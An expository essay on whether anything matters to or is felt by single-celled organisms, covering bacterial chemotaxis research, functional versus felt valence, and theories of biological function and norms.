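# Biological Needs and Felt Value in Single-Celled Organisms

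## Needing, mattering and feeling

Bacteria are single cells with no nerves and no brain, and many of them can swim. Suppose that one of them is in water where sugar is scarce on one side and plentiful on the other. It tends to work its way, swimming straight for a while and then tumbling into a new direction, towards the side with more. There it takes the sugar in and uses it as fuel and building material. Nobody in the debate disputes any of this. What philosophers and some biologists do dispute is how much else is true of the cell. Four claims about it are easy to run together:

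1. Sugar is good for the bacterium.
2. The bacterium responds to sugar in ways that serve its survival.
3. Sugar matters to the bacterium, from its own point of view.
4. The bacterium feels something as pleasant.

Most people accept that sugar is good for the bacterium and that its swimming helps it survive. They disagree about whether it follows that sugar matters to the bacterium, or that the bacterium feels anything. Some hold that things matter to any being that needs them and acts to get them, without claiming that such a being must feel. Others add that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, and conclude that the cell must feel. A sceptic can accept that mattering requires feeling but argue that, since there is no good reason to think the bacterium feels, there is no good reason to think anything matters to it. Few would deny that if the bacterium did enjoy sugar, sugar would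 matter to it.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave an influential argument that need gives rise to concern. He held that a cell has an interest in its own continuation because it must keep producing itself to exist, and that purpose and a point of view first arise with the cell.

Enactivism is a school in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science that grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela and later drew on Jonas. Enactivists hold that because an organism keeps itself going in conditions that could destroy it, its surroundings can be better or worse for it. They call responding to surroundings as better or worse "sense-making", and hold that this is already a basic form of cognition.

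People with otherwise similar views disagree about whether sense-making also brings feeling with it. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) finds the case inconclusive, despite being an enactivist.

### Benefit, need and response

A condition is good for an organism if it helps the organism stay alive or function, whether or not the organism feels or even registers it. An organism needs only what it cannot continue to live or function without. A bacterium needs some source of energy, but if it can live on several foods, it does not need a particular sugar, even though that sugar is good for it.

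Neither notion implies feeling, and people also speak of what is "good for" things that are not alive. Oil is good for an engine because the engine seizes without it, but this does not mean that the engine feels anything. What counts as an engine working well depends on what people built it to do, whereas nobody built the bacterium. Philosophers use the term "biological norms" for standards, set by an organism's own nature or history, by which its states and surroundings count as better or worse for it. Where these standards come from is a separate question. But the engine example shows that "this matters to it" does not follow from "this is good for it" alone.

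A thermostat detects a condition and acts to change it, but does not benefit from doing so. It switches the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when the room is warm again, yet the cold does it no harm, and it is the people in the room who benefit from the warmth. The bacterium, by contrast, benefits from its own response. Something can also be good or bad for an organism that does not respond to it. For example, a bacterium that cannot detect a poison still dies from it.

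A patient under general anaesthesia still needs oxygen, and her body still does much to keep her alive, such as pumping blood and filtering it through her kidneys. If the anaesthetic is working, she feels nothing. So an organism can have needs, and its body can work to meet them, without any feeling.

The patient's case shows only that someone can need something at a moment when she feels nothing, not that a being with no capacity to feel could have needs or that anything could matter to it. The patient felt things this morning and will feel things tonight, and the oxygen may well matter to her for exactly that reason. Thompson also warns against inferring that a bacterium's swimming is unconscious from the fact that conscious animals do some things unconsciously. Much of what people do without awareness, such as making fine adjustments to their posture, may depend on their being conscious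 creatures.

### The two uses of "valence"

Psychologists use "valence" for the positive or negative side of an emotion or mood. *Affect, desire and interpretation* describes a model, defended by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, that places every basic affective feeling on two scales, valence and arousal. Excited anticipation is positive with high arousal, and relaxed happiness is positive with low arousal. Anxiety is negative with high arousal, and depression is negative with low arousal.

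These are all feelings, and the valence here is felt valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is to the one who has it. *Consciousness at sea* reports the view of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks of felt valence as a command within experience, roughly "get more of this" or "get less of this", where "this" is the experience itself. On his account, the command would have nothing to refer to in a being without experiences.

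Biologists who study simple organisms often use "valence" to mean functional valence, the sorting of stimuli into those an organism approaches and those it avoids, with no claim about feeling. Lyon and Kuchling (2021), in *Valuing what happens*, are the main example. They begin with the psychologists' notion of valence as one of the two properties that make up core affect, the foundation of emotion. But they tie it to the ability to tell advantage from harm, and they point out that life ends very quickly without this ability.

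If that is what valence is, researchers can look for it in any living thing. Lyon and Kuchling offer a framework for doing so, even in bacteria, and sketch a first path towards a computational model. They complain that emotion researchers cannot agree whether even animals with brains have emotions, and that organisms without neurons are not discussed at all. Their project is part of a wider programme called "basal cognition". *Reframing cognition* (Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues, 2021) describes this programme as the study of how simple organisms value and exploit their surroundings while avoiding harm. Its researchers hope to learn how organisms that evolved later, including humans, do "the same or similar things".

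Lyon and Kuchling leave open whether the similarity extends to feeling, as the subtitle of *Valuing what happens* indicates with "a biogenic approach to valence and (potentially) affect". Their account gives good grounds for ascribing valence to a bacterium if valence means discriminating advantage from harm, but no grounds for saying that the bacterium finds sugar pleasant. The argument that bacteria are halfway to an emotion because they have valence, and valence is half of affect, uses "valence" in two different senses.

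The term "affect" does not reliably mark the boundary between functional and felt states either. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* uses it for positive or negative states that influence motivation, learning and action, and explicitly does not assume that anyone consciously feels them. In an extreme example of functional usage, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, describes shape-memory alloys and piezoelectric polymers as "valence-sensitive" because they respond differently to different stimuli in ways that resemble preference or avoidance. She does not attribute cognition or feeling to these materials. But if they can come this close to functional valence, then functional valence in a cell is weak evidence that the cell feels anything.

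One might argue that a bacterium feels because it selects one direction over another, selecting involves valuing, and valuing involves affect. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* rejects the general form of this argument. If all valuing involved affect, affect would accompany every choice, but many choices are automatic, possibly just reflex responses to a narrow range of stimuli. The paper proposes reserving affect for choices that an animal has learned and carries over to later decisions in complex situations. A biopsychist, someone who thinks that all living things feel, need not accept this theory, but anyone who infers feeling from choice has to argue for that step.

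### "Sentience", old and new

In this dispute, sentience means the capacity to feel. Thompson adds that feelings are by nature pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral, so his definition of sentience includes felt valence. Nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes used the word for mere responsiveness to stimuli. Thompson cites Michael Foster's 1883 textbook, which describes a stimulus acting on "some sentient surface". By that standard, bacteria are plainly sentient.

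The older meaning has never fully disappeared. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, Varela said that an amoeba distinguishes between what it likes and what it doesn't like, and that "in that sense, there is sentience". He also said that there was no consciousness of pain or pleasure. Thompson thinks that by "sentience" Varela meant the preferences an amoeba shows when it approaches some things and avoids others.

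Dodig-Crnkovic does something similar, more recently and much more systematically. She credits bacteria with "minimal sentience" because they move towards nutrients and away from toxins, but elsewhere lists them as having no subjective experience. These claims are consistent because she explains that such words refer to functional regulation at the lowest levels of life. However, she defines sentience in terms of "meaningful experiences of preference", so a reader who misses the explanation will think she believes cells have experiences. When an author calls bacteria sentient, it is worth checking whether the word means anything more than "responsive".

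### What a "point of view" is

The claim that sugar matters to the bacterium from its own point of view is also ambiguous. In the weakest sense, a point of view is just a standard by which events count as favourable or unfavourable. A surveyor can say that clay is the wrong soil from the point of view of the foundations without implying that foundations think. Enactivists mean at least this much when they ascribe a perspective to a cell. In Thompson's account, an organism that has to keep itself going sets up a perspective from which its interactions with the world are good or bad, because some help it continue and others degrade it.

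Jonas made a stronger claim, that the organism is a centre of concern. An observer could apply a standard to it, but the organism is also itself directed at meeting that standard. He wrote of its "absolute interest" in its own being and continuation. Thompson says that this concern belongs to the whole way a self-producing thing exists and is not supposed to be a mental state. So a centre of concern is not by definition a subject of experience, a being to which things seem or feel some way. Jonas himself, however, linked value and feeling and seems to have thought that whatever has one has the other.

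It is easy to slip from one sense to another. Andreas Weber and Varela wrote in 2002 that "it is in life's incessant need, that a subjective perspective is established". If a subjective perspective is only a standard of better and worse, this is close to a truism about anything that has needs. If it means concern, the claim is Jonas's thesis and depends on his argument. If it means a subject of experience, then, as Thompson objects, Weber and Varela never explain why need should produce one.

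Sugar can matter to the bacterium only if the bacterium is at least a centre of concern. The main question is whether something can be a centre of concern without being a subject of experience.

### How far feeling extends

In his 1892 essay "Our Monism", published in *The Monist*, the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel distinguished three views about what can feel. Panpsychism attributes feeling to all matter. Biopsychism treats it as a vital activity of all organisms and of nothing else. Haeckel used "zoopsychism" for the view that "real soul-life", in which feeling and will have become separate, belongs only to the higher animals and is most developed in human beings. The term now refers more loosely to the view that, among living things, only animals, or only some animals, are sentient.

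Thompson drops biopsychism's claim that only organisms are sentient, since it would require deciding whether robots and other non-organisms could be sentient. He claims only that if something is an organism, then it is sentient. A panpsychist can accept this too, because someone who grants a trace of feeling to every particle still has to say which collections of particles make up a single feeling individual, and one possible answer is the living ones.

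All three positions are about feeling, and they do not settle the question of mattering. A zoopsychist who thinks that bacteria feel nothing may still hold that sugar matters to them, provided that mattering does not require feeling.

Haeckel was a panpsychist. His simplest example was the making of cinnabar from sulphur and mercury, which he thought possible only if the particles of the two elements feel each other and move together by attraction. *Panpsychism and Panbiotism*, a reply in the same journal, argues that he generalises wrongly. Sentient beings seek pleasure and avoid pain, but it does not follow that every attraction is due to pleasure or every repulsion to pain. The objection also applies to cells, since the fact that a bacterium seeks sugar does not show that it enjoys it.

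The same reply also disputes the idea, which it traces to Kant and the psychologist Alexander Bain, that pleasure accompanies what furthers life and pain accompanies what hinders it. A growing tooth usually hurts as much as a decaying one, and a drug that speeds the decay and kills the nerve stops the pain. So even in creatures that certainly feel, what is pleasant can differ from what is beneficial. Even if someone established that bacteria are sentient, they would therefore need a further argument to show that bacteria find sugar pleasant.

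## How a bacterium seeks and avoids

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims towards some chemicals and away from others. Biologists have studied this behaviour, called chemotaxis, for more than half a century and know most of the steps by which a chemical outside the cell changes how the cell swims. They can therefore ask fairly precisely what the cell responds to, and whether this is the same as what benefits it.

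### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. It swims by rotating about six helical filaments, called flagella, each with its own motor at the base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run". When motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell "tumbles" more or less on the spot, then sets off in a roughly random new direction. Berg (1988) reports in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that runs last about one second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. The cells swim at about 20 micrometres a second, or twenty times their own width.

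If the water is the same everywhere, the cell wanders. If there is more of an attractant on one side, runs that happen to go that way last longer, while runs the other way last about as long as they would in uniform water. The cell therefore drifts towards the food without ever turning towards it. When Berg simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each, they drifted up the gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of their swimming speed.

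To do this, the cell must detect changes in its surroundings as it swims. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that it compares concentrations over time. They suddenly switched cells of *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform concentration of attractant to another. The cells tumbled after a drop and swam smoothly after a rise, even though there was no spatial gradient to detect. Comparing concentrations at the cell's front and back would not work, because a moving cell absorbs more molecules in front whichever way it is going, so every direction would register as an improvement.

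### From receptor to motor

Receptor proteins sit in the cell's inner membrane, and attractants such as the amino acids serine and aspartate bind to them from outside. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes how the receptors form pairs, the pairs group in threes, and these clusters hold a linker protein called CheW and an enzyme called CheA on the inner side.

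CheA is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. It attaches them to itself and then passes them to a small messenger protein, CheY. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes how CheY carrying a phosphate diffuses to the flagellar motors and binds to them, making them more likely to switch to clockwise rotation and the cell more likely to tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the effect does not last. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less phosphate-carrying CheY reaches the motors, and the run lasts longer. Repellents have the opposite effect.

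With only these parts, a cell that had reached a moderately rich patch would keep running and could not respond to a further rise. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. Receptors with more methyl groups make CheA more active. CheB works faster when CheA has given it a phosphate. So when an attractant makes CheA less active, CheB also slows down and methyl groups build up. CheA then returns to its earlier level of activity even though the attractant is still there, a process biologists call adaptation.

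Adaptation takes a few seconds, which gives the cell a kind of memory. Receptor binding depends on the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups still depends on the concentration a few seconds earlier.

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back this memory goes. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and gave them very short pulses of attractant from a pipette. After a pulse, the motor spent more time turning counterclockwise for about a second, then less than usual for about three seconds, and then went back to normal. One can write the result as a formula. If *b* is the fraction of time the motor spends turning counterclockwise and *c* is the concentration, the change in *b* at time *t* is

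$$\Delta b(t) \propto \int_0^{4} w(s)\,c(t-s)\,ds, \qquad \int_0^{4} w(s)\,ds = 0,$$

where *s* counts seconds into the past. The weight *w* is positive for the last second and negative for the three seconds before it. Since the weights cancel out, a steady concentration makes no difference, however high it is. A cell that has been in plenty of aspartate for a while tumbles about as often as a cell that has been in very little. Mutants without CheR and CheB still responded to the past second but did not compare it with what came before.

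Berg suggests that we might call the signal that controls tumbling "happiness". In his simulation, this is a number that rises when the concentration over the last second is higher than over the previous three. The signal is a good example of how little functional valence requires. The explanation of the swimming is the same whether or not the cell feels anything when the signal rises. That does not prove the cell feels nothing, since a full account of the nerve signals behind a person's movements might not mention feeling either.

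### Is the cell tracking food?

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that seemed to rule out nourishment as the reason *E. coli* swims towards sugar. He measured attraction with a version of a nineteenth-century test, which the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* explains. The experimenter fills a thin tube with a chemical and puts its open end among the bacteria. The chemical diffuses out, attracted cells swim in, and the experimenter counts them by growing them into colonies.

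Mutants that could not metabolize the sugar galactose still swam towards it normally. Bacteria also gathered around chemicals they could not metabolize at all. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists Adler's other findings. Some chemicals that the cells used heavily did not attract them, and some mutants no longer swam towards an attractant they could still metabolize. Attractants still attracted cells when the water contained another chemical the cells could metabolize. Attractants with similar structures interfered with each other, while unrelated ones did not, which makes sense if similar molecules compete for the same receptor. Adler concluded "that extensive metabolism of the attractants is not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis".

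Later work showed that galactose does not have to enter the cell to cause a response. Most mutants that transported galactose poorly still responded to it almost normally, because the response depends on how much of a particular binding protein has galactose attached. Similarly, some of the pulses in the memory experiments contained α-methylaspartate, which *E. coli* cannot metabolize.

This pathway tracks changes in how many receptors have something bound to them. Outside the laboratory, these changes often accompany changes in the food supply, which presumably helps explain why the receptors evolved. But the food's effect on the cell does not influence the response.

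### Steering by metabolism

Bacteria, including *E. coli*, also behave in ways that Adler's experiments do not cover. In "energy taxis", a cell responds to changes in its own energy production. *The Molecular Mechanism of Nitrate Chemotaxis via Direct Ligand Binding* distinguishes this from ordinary chemotaxis because the cell senses the consequences of metabolizing a chemical rather than the chemical itself.

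*E. coli* has two receptors that can sense changes in its energy state. According to *Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system*, the receptor Aer responds to the state of the chain of reactions that passes electrons to release energy. The other, Tsr, detects serine but also responds to the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across the membrane that powers much of the cell's work, including its flagellar motors. Energy taxis may explain a disagreement about glycerol. Adler found that *E. coli* metabolizes glycerol extensively but is not attracted to it. In 1997 Igor Zhulin and colleagues, working with similar concentrations, found that the bacterium is attracted to it.

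In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, energy taxis dominates, and the results are nearly the reverse of Adler's. Versions of an attractant that the cell cannot metabolize do not attract it. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the cell stops responding to that one but still responds to the others. If the cell already has something else to metabolize, it does not pursue any of the attractants tested.

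Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much seeking and avoiding a cell could do without receptors. Their simulated bacteria each contain a simple metabolism. A catalyst turns a material resource and an energy resource into more of the same catalyst, plus waste. The catalyst also breaks down over time, so without new resources the process stops. The only link to behaviour is that a cell with more catalyst is more likely to tumble. A well-supplied cell therefore tumbles in place, and a badly supplied one keeps moving until it happens on a better supply. This is cruder than what *E. coli* does with its receptors, since the cell stops where conditions are good instead of following a gradient towards them.

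The simulation started with 100 of these cells spread evenly over a square, and they gathered around a source of both resources. They stopped gathering there when a second, equally usable pair of resources was available everywhere. When the experimenters added a chemical that blocked the use of one resource, the cells left that resource and continued to collect around another. They moved away from a metabolic poison, although they could detect it only through its effect on their metabolism. In another experiment, a resource attracted only cells that had already picked up a compound needed to use it. The last experiment combined two resource gradients with a patch of poison, and the cells collected where the overall effect on their metabolism was good enough rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

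The model shows that a metabolism can guide movement without sensors, but it is weaker evidence about real bacteria. Egbert and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and they chose the reaction energies by hand, partly so that the model would display the behaviour that interested them. In the model, moving uses no energy and the cells never use up their surroundings. They suggest that fumarate may play a similar role in real cells. This product of metabolism acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, but when they wrote, nobody had tested whether it steers cells in this way.

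The model ties what a cell approaches more closely to what benefits it, since the simulated cell is not attracted to a sugar it cannot use. This kind of mechanism is relevant to enactivists, who think it important that organisms can register how well they are keeping themselves going, a capacity they call adaptivity. But the simulated cell responds only to the amount of catalyst, so it would not avoid a poison that damaged it without lowering that amount. In a later modelling study, *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found situations in which simple behaviour based only on metabolism fails to keep a cell alive for longer, and others in which simple behaviour based only on the surroundings fails. A switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively.

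### Moving towards poison

The mutants that swam to galactose got nothing from it, but they were not obviously worse off. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections, moves on surfaces by "twitching", which means extending hair-like fibres and pulling itself along by them. *Reconfigurable Microfluidic Circuits for Isolating and Retrieving Cells of Interest* gives its speed as about 0.2 to 0.5 micrometres a minute, thousands of times slower than *E. coli* swims.

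Oliveira, Wheeler and colleagues (2022), in *Suicidal chemotaxis in bacteria*, found that twitching cells moved towards the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, although the researchers had predicted that cells would move away from antibiotics. They let the cells settle in a narrow channel with the drug flowing in on one side only. The drug's highest concentration was ten times the minimum inhibitory concentration, which is the lowest that stops detectable growth in an ordinary culture. The cells moved in no particular direction for about five hours, then began to move towards the drug. This bias was clear across 10,714 tracks and absent from the 8,138 tracks recorded in a channel without the drug.

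The team repeated this with weaker and stronger gradients. When the drug reached only a tenth of the inhibitory concentration, the cells showed no preference. In stronger gradients, at the peak of the response, about 2.5 to 4 cells moved towards the drug for every one that moved away. Some entered regions with up to 1,000 times the inhibitory concentration and kept moving. Cells also moved towards three other antibiotics that work in different ways, and towards hydrogen peroxide, which suggests they were responding to damage rather than to any particular drug.

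The cells may have been moving towards food rather than the drug itself, since bacteria grow best where there is least antibiotic and use up the nutrients there. To test this, the team supplied a tenth as much nutrient on the drug's side as on the other. The cells first moved towards the side with more nutrient, but after about seven and a half hours they turned round and moved towards the drug.

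To find out what happened to the cells that had migrated, Oliveira and colleagues trapped them by redrawing the channel's liquid walls during the experiment. They then washed out the antibiotic and added fresh nutrients. The cells that had gone furthest formed no colonies, and those still in the chamber did not divide in more than 36 hours. Leftover antibiotic was not the cause, because when the team put about 25 healthy cells into the same chamber, the cells covered its floor within a day. A few colonies grew when the trapped group included cells that had only just set off, but most of these colonies came from a mutant with impaired chemotaxis that the team had mixed in.

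Oliveira and colleagues think that the bacteria move towards the toxin as a counter-attack. In nature, a gradient of toxin often comes from a competing colony nearby. Many of the migrating cells made pyocins, toxins that kill other bacteria, and released them by bursting. Fluid from a rival strain that inhibits *P. aeruginosa* also attracted the cells, but fluid from a harmless strain did not. *The type IV pilus steering committee*, a later review, adds that *P. aeruginosa* moves towards certain peptides from another bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, and makes more of its weapons on the way. That fits the idea of an attack, but nobody saw those peptides harm *P. aeruginosa*, so damage may not be the only trigger.

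The explanation is plausible but not proven. Oliveira and colleagues do not know how the cells detect the gradient, and they cannot rule out that some secondary effect of the antibiotic guides them. They also note that some cells might survive the journey in other conditions, for example if the toxin were already fading.

### When approach and benefit come apart

A bacterium's movement towards something does not show that the thing is good for it. *E. coli* swims towards galactose that it cannot use, and *P. aeruginosa* moves towards a drug that kills it. These cases rule out the simplest account of value for a cell, on which sugar is good for the cell just because the cell moves towards it. Calling the drug bad for *P. aeruginosa* requires a standard other than the cell's movements. Survival is an obvious candidate, and nothing in these experiments counts against it.

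The standard may not be so simple, though. If the counter-attack explanation is right, a response that kills the cell can still benefit its lineage, because the cell's relatives gain when their rivals die. Oliveira and colleagues compare this to social insects, whose workers die attacking other colonies. In the laboratory channel no bacteria gain, because there is no rival at the other end.

Functional valence also becomes harder to apply. If approach is the test, ciprofloxacin has positive valence for *P. aeruginosa*. But Lyon and Kuchling's test is whether the cell distinguishes advantage from harm, and the cell may well have registered the harm and moved towards the antibiotic anyway.

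These findings don't show that bacteria feel nothing, or that nothing matters to them. In people too, what is pleasant isn't always beneficial, so someone who thinks that bacteria feel can accept every experiment described here. But they would have difficulty saying what the bacterium feels. If cells enjoy whatever they approach, *P. aeruginosa* enjoys the antibiotic. If it is attacking, the closer human parallel might be anger, which is often unpleasant but still drives people towards whatever provoked it. The cell's movements are equally consistent with enjoyment, something like anger, or no feeling at all.

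## What makes a condition good or bad for a cell

Philosophers disagree about where the standard comes from when we call ciprofloxacin bad for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. On the selection account, the standard comes from what natural selection favoured in the cell's ancestors. On the organizational account, it comes from the way the cell's parts sustain the whole cell while the cell sustains them. On the projection account, the cell has no standard of its own, and people supply one when they describe the cell.

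Most of this debate is about functions, meaning what parts are for, rather than what is good for whole organisms. The two are connected because a part with a function can fail to perform it. If a protein's function is to pump poison out of the cell, a copy that leaves the poison inside is defective, and anything that jams the pump is to that extent bad for the cell.

### What natural selection favoured

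Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in papers from 1991 onwards, developed the best-known versions of the selection account. Roughly, a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept traits of that kind. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave more descendants, so pumping blood is the heart's function.

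The same reasoning applies to *E. coli*. Cells that made longer runs towards galactose presumably found more fuel and left more descendants. If so, the function of the response to galactose is to find food. It kept that function in Adler's mutants, even though it no longer helped them.

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) gives the standard example of a frog that snaps at small black spots. Frogs evolved to do this because such spots were often flies, which are good for frogs. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it has made a mistake, even if every part of the frog works exactly as it did in its ancestors.

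The selection account explains well how a part can malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what hearts did in the past. But this also means that nothing a particular heart does, or could do, affects its function. Critics find this odd because they expect a function to help explain how the organism works now.

The account's reliance on history causes a more serious problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that it covers only things that have undergone natural selection, which leaves out synthetic organisms and protocells, the simple precursors of living cells. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell. It would swim, take in sugar and starve without it, as the original does, but because it would have no ancestors, none of its parts would have a function on the selection account.

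Millikan accepts the parallel result for a human double that comes into existence by chance. One can accept it for functions, since "what is this part for?" may well be a question about history. It is much harder to accept that sugar is not good for the copied cell. The copy came from a laboratory, but it will still fall apart without sugar. So selection may explain what a cell's parts are for, but it does not seem to fully explain why a condition is good for the cell.

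### What keeps the cell going

The organizational account starts from what the cell is doing now. *La dimensión teleológica del concepto de función biológica desde la perspectiva organizacional* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2010) divides most earlier theories of function into two families. Etiological theories, including the selection account, explain a function by how the trait came to be there. Dispositional theories explain it by what the trait contributes at present. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno wanted a theory that does both, and they had set one out the year before. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) ties functions to "closure", which means that the parts of a system depend on each other in a loop.

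A bacterium's membrane keeps its enzymes from drifting apart and becoming too dilute to do anything. Some of those enzymes make the fatty molecules that the cell needs to repair and extend the membrane. So the membrane exists now partly because of what it did earlier, and the same is true of the enzymes. On the organizational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system's organization and that organization in turn produces and maintains the part. Mossio and colleagues also require the system to be differentiated, meaning it has distinct parts that make distinct contributions.

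The membrane meets these requirements, and so does the membrane of the copied cell as soon as that cell is working, which is a clear advantage over the selection account. A spark plug does not meet them, because it helps keep an engine running but the engine does not make spark plugs. On this view, conditions are good for the cell if they help the loop continue and bad for it if they interfere.

Failure is harder to explain. If a part has its function because it contributes, then a part that stops contributing seems to lose its function, yet we want to say that it still has the function and is failing to perform it. Saborido and Moreno later tried to explain malfunction in organizational terms, for use in the debate about health and disease. They hold that being alive is enough to bring norms with it, and that these norms embody objective values.

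Sceptics doubt the last step, because the fact that a bacterium will cease to exist if its membrane fails does not show that this would be bad, even for the bacterium. Some critics argue that the organizational account relies on a hidden value judgement by treating persistence as the one good of a living system. Its defenders can reply that the choice of persistence is not arbitrary, because the cell exists only as long as its activity meets this standard, which is not true of any other standard an observer might propose, such as being large or moving quickly.

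That is a good reason to choose persistence as the cell's standard if it has one at all, but it is less clear that it shows the cell has a standard.

### Kant, and the observer's standard

Immanuel Kant discussed living things as "natural purposes" in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), and people on both sides of this dispute draw on him. He observed that a tree is in a sense both cause and effect of itself. It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning outside material into its own substance. It makes its leaves but also depends on them, and will die if it keeps losing them. A watch differs because its parts move one another but do not produce one another, and it cannot replace a missing part or repair itself.

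So far this resembles the organizational account. But Kant did not think we can know that purposes are real features of trees. He held that we have to study organisms as if their parts existed for the sake of the whole, because minds like ours will never understand them through mechanical causes alone. He thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain even a blade of grass mechanically. He called the idea of a natural purpose "regulative", meaning that it guides inquiry, rather than "constitutive", meaning that it is part of what we know about the object.

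For Kant, people have no real choice about describing organisms in this way. Later versions of the projection account give the observer more freedom. John Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that nature contains causes but no functions until someone assigns them. On his view, we say the heart is for pumping because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing was to glorify God by thumping, Searle suggests, we would say hearts are for thumping and the loudest are the best.

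One difficulty for Searle is that the standard doesn't seem to vary with what the observer values. A doctor treating an infection wants the bacteria dead, but she still judges the antibiotic to be bad for them, and she prescribes it for that reason.

A projectionist can answer that the doctor is judging by a standard she does not share, as a chess player does when she sees which moves would be good for her opponent. It is an objective fact that the antibiotic shortens the cell's life and is therefore bad by the standard of survival. The projectionist denies only that anything about the cell makes survival the standard. In chess, the rules and the opponent's wish to win set the standard. The cell has no rules and, as far as anyone knows, no wishes, so the other two accounts must identify something else that sets the standard for it.

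### Canguilhem's amoeba

The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem thought that being alive is enough to make conditions good or bad for an organism. His best-known formula is that to live is to prefer and to exclude, even for an amoeba. An essay published by transversal describes single-celled organisms as an important model for his idea that choice and judgment have their roots in life. *The Normal and the Pathological* (Canguilhem, 2000), which goes back to his 1943 medical thesis, argues that doctors aim at a state because the patient already finds it normal, not that the state is normal because doctors aim at it. On his account, medicine continues life's own effort against whatever obstructs its preservation and development.

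Canguilhem mainly contrasts organisms with the moving bodies that physics studies. No direction or speed is the proper one for a moving body, which is why there is a science of diseased organisms but not of diseased planets. Even a very simple organism, however, takes some things in and expels others. If waste builds up and poisons it, every step obeys the laws of chemistry, but the result goes against the organism's own activity, which he calls the norm.

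Canguilhem called life "an unconscious position of value", meaning that it posits values without being aware of doing so, and he denied that he was ascribing human content to biological norms. *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination* likewise traces what he counts as normal to a constant activity of choice and preference in living things. *The Dynamic Polarity of Life and the Concept of Normativity* quotes a 1974 encyclopedia article in which living means giving value to the objects and circumstances of one's own experience. The word "experience" is awkward to apply to an amoeba without implying that it feels. A remark in the thesis that lower organisms show reactions of "hedonic value" raises the same problem, since "hedonic" normally refers to pleasure. Canguilhem does not argue in these passages that an amoeba feels pleasure.

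He argues from continuity, asking how human beings could have come to make value judgments if nothing of the kind existed "in embryo" in life. This is suggestive, but weak as an argument against projection. Human judgment must have had precursors, but they need not have been simpler forms of judgment. On the selection account, creatures could sort stimuli because sorting helped their ancestors, and their descendants could later have become able to evaluate things.

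Taking "prefer and exclude" literally would also make the antibiotic good for *Pseudomonas*. Canguilhem avoids this by taking preservation and development as the norms that life struggles for. But then preservation and development determine what is good for the cell, and its preferences add little to what the organizational account already provides.

### The viability boundary

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave the idea of preservation a mathematical form in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An organism has "essential variables", such as temperature or blood sugar, that must stay within limits for it to survive. Its state can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable. The states in which the organism can keep itself alive form a region of this space, and the edge of that region is the viability boundary.

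If *x* is the organism's state and *e* its surroundings, its state changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,e).$$

Let *T*(*x*, *e*) be the time an organism in state *x* takes to reach the boundary if its surroundings *e* stay as they are. One simple way to rank conditions is to call *e* better than *e*′ for that organism if *T*(*x*, *e*) is greater than *T*(*x*, *e*′).

Take an imaginary cell with 10 units of energy that spends 2 units an hour and dies when it has none left. If it takes in *i* units an hour from sugar, its energy after *t* hours is 10 + (*i* − 2)*t*. When *i* is less than 2, it reaches zero after

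$$T = \frac{10}{2-i} \text{ hours.}$$

| Intake per hour | Change in energy per hour | Time until death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 5 hours |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 20 hours |
| 2 | 0 | Energy stays at 10 |
| 2.5 | +0.5 | The cell moves away from the boundary |

Suppose a cell has 10 units of energy in reserve and spends 2 units an hour. With no intake, it dies after 5 hours. An intake of 1.5 units an hour is good for the cell because it lives 15 hours longer, though this isn't enough to keep it alive indefinitely. "Good for" is therefore a comparison between conditions. A poison that doubles the cell's spending is bad for it because, with no intake, the cell dies after 2.5 hours instead of 5. A cell can also be attracted to something that doesn't benefit it. If it spends an extra 0.5 units an hour chasing a sugar it cannot use, it dies after 4 hours instead of 5.

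Real cells are more complicated. They have many essential variables, some of which can be too high as well as too low, and they can store only a limited amount of energy. A condition can also be better for one variable and worse for another. But facts about the cell and its surroundings still determine how long it will last.

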